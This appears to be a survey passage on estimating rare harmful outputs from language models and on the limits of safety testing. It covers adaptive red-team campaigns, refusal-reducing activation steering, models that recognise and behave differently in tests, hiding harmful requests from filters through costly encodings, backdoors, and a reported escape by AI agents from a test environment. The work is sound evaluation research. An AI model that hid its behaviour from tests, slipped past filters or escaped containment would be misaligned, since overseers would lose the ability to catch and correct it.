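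Testers can also run a campaign, in which they adapt each prompt to the model's earlier replies. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign provokes harm from an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. A campaign that provokes no harm multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to do the same when the two harm rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent. But if q₀ is 0.85, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5, and if q₀ is also 0.9, it provides no evidence. Interpreting a failed campaign therefore requires knowing q₀ as well as q₁, the attack's success rate on unsafe models.

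To measure q₁, the tester needs a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Because the prompts in a campaign depend on each other, each campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains.

Kaur's rates are illustrations, and adapting prompts doesn't guarantee a high q₁. If one prompt in 100,000 is harmful and the harmful prompts are randomly placed, the hidden-trigger bound implies that reaching q₁ = 0.9 takes at least 90,000 prompts. For randomly placed failures, the bound therefore already resolves how well adaptive testing performs on rare harms, which Kaur calls the most important open question for these results. Campaigns can do much better when failures follow a pattern, such as requests in role-play or in languages rare in training.

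### Estimating rates too low to observe

A tester who sees no failures in n tests can't distinguish a failure rate of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20 by counting. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability p that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the highest values.

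The method of Jones and colleagues assumes that −ln p for the most dangerous prompts shrinks as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest p is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when prompts become ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, it falls to 6.1 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and to 4.1 for the worst of 100,000, where p is about 1.7 percent. This example uses two values, but Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest.

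They tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models, and mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50.

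The method requires test prompts from the same distribution as the deployment prompts. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. The method also assumes that the ten worst test prompts resemble the even worse prompts that the test missed. A backdoor can violate this assumption, because a model that fails completely on one special prompt can have ordinary values of p on all the others.

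Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the more controlled problem of estimating how often a model's most likely next token is a particular one when prompts are drawn at random. They used small models with one, two or four layers so that they could find the true rates by running 4.3 billion prompts. These rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

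One approach was importance sampling, in which the tester draws prompts from a distribution where failures are more common and weights each prompt by its original probability divided by its new one. If every failing prompt becomes 100,000 times more likely, a failure rate of one in a million rises to one in ten. Each failure then counts as 1/100,000, and a few hundred samples give a good estimate. But the tester has to find such a distribution, which Wu and Hilton describe as at least as hard as searching for adversarial examples.

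Their other approach uses the model's internal activations from just before it outputs a token. They split each activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method doesn't require searching for a failing prompt, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling gave better estimates overall.

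In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the comparison on the same models. They point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which are unknown in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no failing prompt. The method based on independent parts overestimated the rates, especially for the rarest tokens.

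Parulekar and Liu's own method splits the rare event into steps. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the activations at each of nine steps, the estimated probability is one in a billion. This method was less biased, but some of its estimates were far too low because its model of typical activations didn't match the real ones. It performed better when overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad. The method that overestimates performed better when underestimates were much worse, so it may be better for a safety audit.

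Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to much larger models to estimate how often the reply to a fixed prompt is harmful. To get more harmful replies, they made the model refuse less often by adding a vector to its activations. They weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates near one in 10,000. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, so the check doesn't extend far below that rate.

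The altered model must also be able to fail in all the ways the original does. Suppose half of the original's harmful replies are of a kind that the altered model produces once in a million samples. A tester who draws 1,000 samples will almost always report about half the true rate, with no sign that anything is missing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that when importance sampling is used on agents, which are models that take actions, it produces many failures on purpose, and severe ones could do damage during the test.

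### Models that recognise tests

Every method discussed so far becomes unreliable if the model behaves differently during tests. The two-point bound with separate test and deployment distributions covers this case if the trigger is any sign that an input comes from real use. If the model detects every test, the trigger never occurs in testing, so more tests of the same kind don't reduce the possible error.

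Testers also need more tests when a model can detect only some of them. Suppose a model causes harm in 1 percent of real conversations but causes none in tests it detects, and it detects 90 percent of tests. Its harm rate in testing is then 0.1 percent, so catching at least one failure with 95 percent probability takes 2,995 tests instead of 299.

Researchers often measure how well a model recognizes tests by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript, where guessing gives 0.5. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts and found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026). *EvalDetectBench* also shows that these values depend on the wording of the question and on which model wrote the transcripts, so the exact figures should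 be treated with caution.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models. For all six, the classifiers separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. A classifier can succeed at this even if the model never uses the difference.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when the models state that they are being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during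 tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. That remedy requires access to the model's internals.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Many developers use filters to block harmful prompts to a language model or harmful replies from it. A filter that uses much less computing time than the model keeps the service cheap. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that both kinds of filter face computational barriers.

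A user can hide a request in a prompt that takes a lot of computing to decode. Suppose decoding takes ten seconds and the filter has one second. If the encoding is secure, the filter can't distinguish a hidden harmful request from a hidden harmless one, so it has to block both or pass both. If it passes the harmful one, the model has enough time to decode it and may comply. An efficient filter therefore can't catch every harmful prompt without also blocking some harmless ones.

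The argument requires a model that decodes such messages and follows them. It doesn't show how often existing filters fail. A developer can block all messages the filter can't read, which may do little harm if few honest users send them. A filter with as much computing time as the model could decode the message too. The theorem also assumes the filter has only black-box access to the model, so it doesn't cover monitors that read the model's activations after the model has decoded the request.

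### Impossibility claims about every possible system

Some recent papers claim that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that it is coNP-complete to check whether a policy (a function from inputs to outputs) is perfectly safe. The proof turns any logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. As with the hardness results for ReLU networks, this means that no fast method works for every policy unless P = NP, though a particular model may still be easy to check.

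Yao responds that worst-case analysis is appropriate because capable systems seek out unusual situations. This is a good reason to consider the worst input to the model a developer has built. But the theorem also takes the worst case over all possible models, and the developer chooses which model to build.

Yao also claims that the result covers realistic safety standards, such as one failure in a billion. But the theorem applies only to tolerances below the smallest non-zero failure rate a policy can have, which is 2^−m for m-bit inputs. With inputs of 30 bits or more, that rate is below one in a billion, so the theorem doesn't apply to this standard. About 3 billion random tests without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that a policy meets it. That is a lot of tests, but the number doesn't grow with the length of the input.

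Yao also states a theorem that safe ReLU networks have measure zero, meaning that randomly chosen weights would almost never produce one. The proof shows at most that the boundary between safe and unsafe networks has measure zero. For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and is safe when wx + b is always positive. Every w between −0.4 and 0.4 is then safe with every b between 0.5 and 1.5, and these choices form a rectangle, which has nonzero area. In Yao's experiment with 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372 percent met the safety threshold, a small share but well above zero.

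Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that, for large n, no fixed proof system can prove that a specific interaction, consisting of an input, an output and a safety rule, both follows the rule and has Kolmogorov complexity above n. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and print the interaction, which would then have low complexity, contradicting the proved statement.

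Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the claim about complexity is the part that can't be proved. Proving that an output follows the rule can be easy. If the rule bans digits, for example, a program can check any output in one pass, however complex it is. The theorem therefore doesn't imply Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all complex interactions that follow the rules.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, show that, under mild conditions, no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. They rely on Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Any search for violations that always stops will miss them in infinitely many unsafe programs, even if it uses a machine-learning system to suggest attacks, and however well developers train that system.

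The theorem is about programs in general, and Kang and Kim state that someone may still prove a particular program safe. They acknowledge that undecidability doesn't strictly apply to real machines, which have finite memory. A language model with limited prompt and reply lengths has finitely many possible interactions, so the obstacle to checking them all is how many there are.

A proof can cover all possible inputs without testing each one. Suppose a program blocks every reply from a language model except 20 that a person has approved. Checking that short program is enough to prove that users see only approved replies, even if nobody understands the model. Such a restriction would make most language models much less useful.

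A proof also covers only the system it describes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment through its package registry, which had limited internet access, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kang and Kim use the case to show that a monitor contains a program only if every way out passes through it. A correct proof about the monitored routes would not have prevented the escape.
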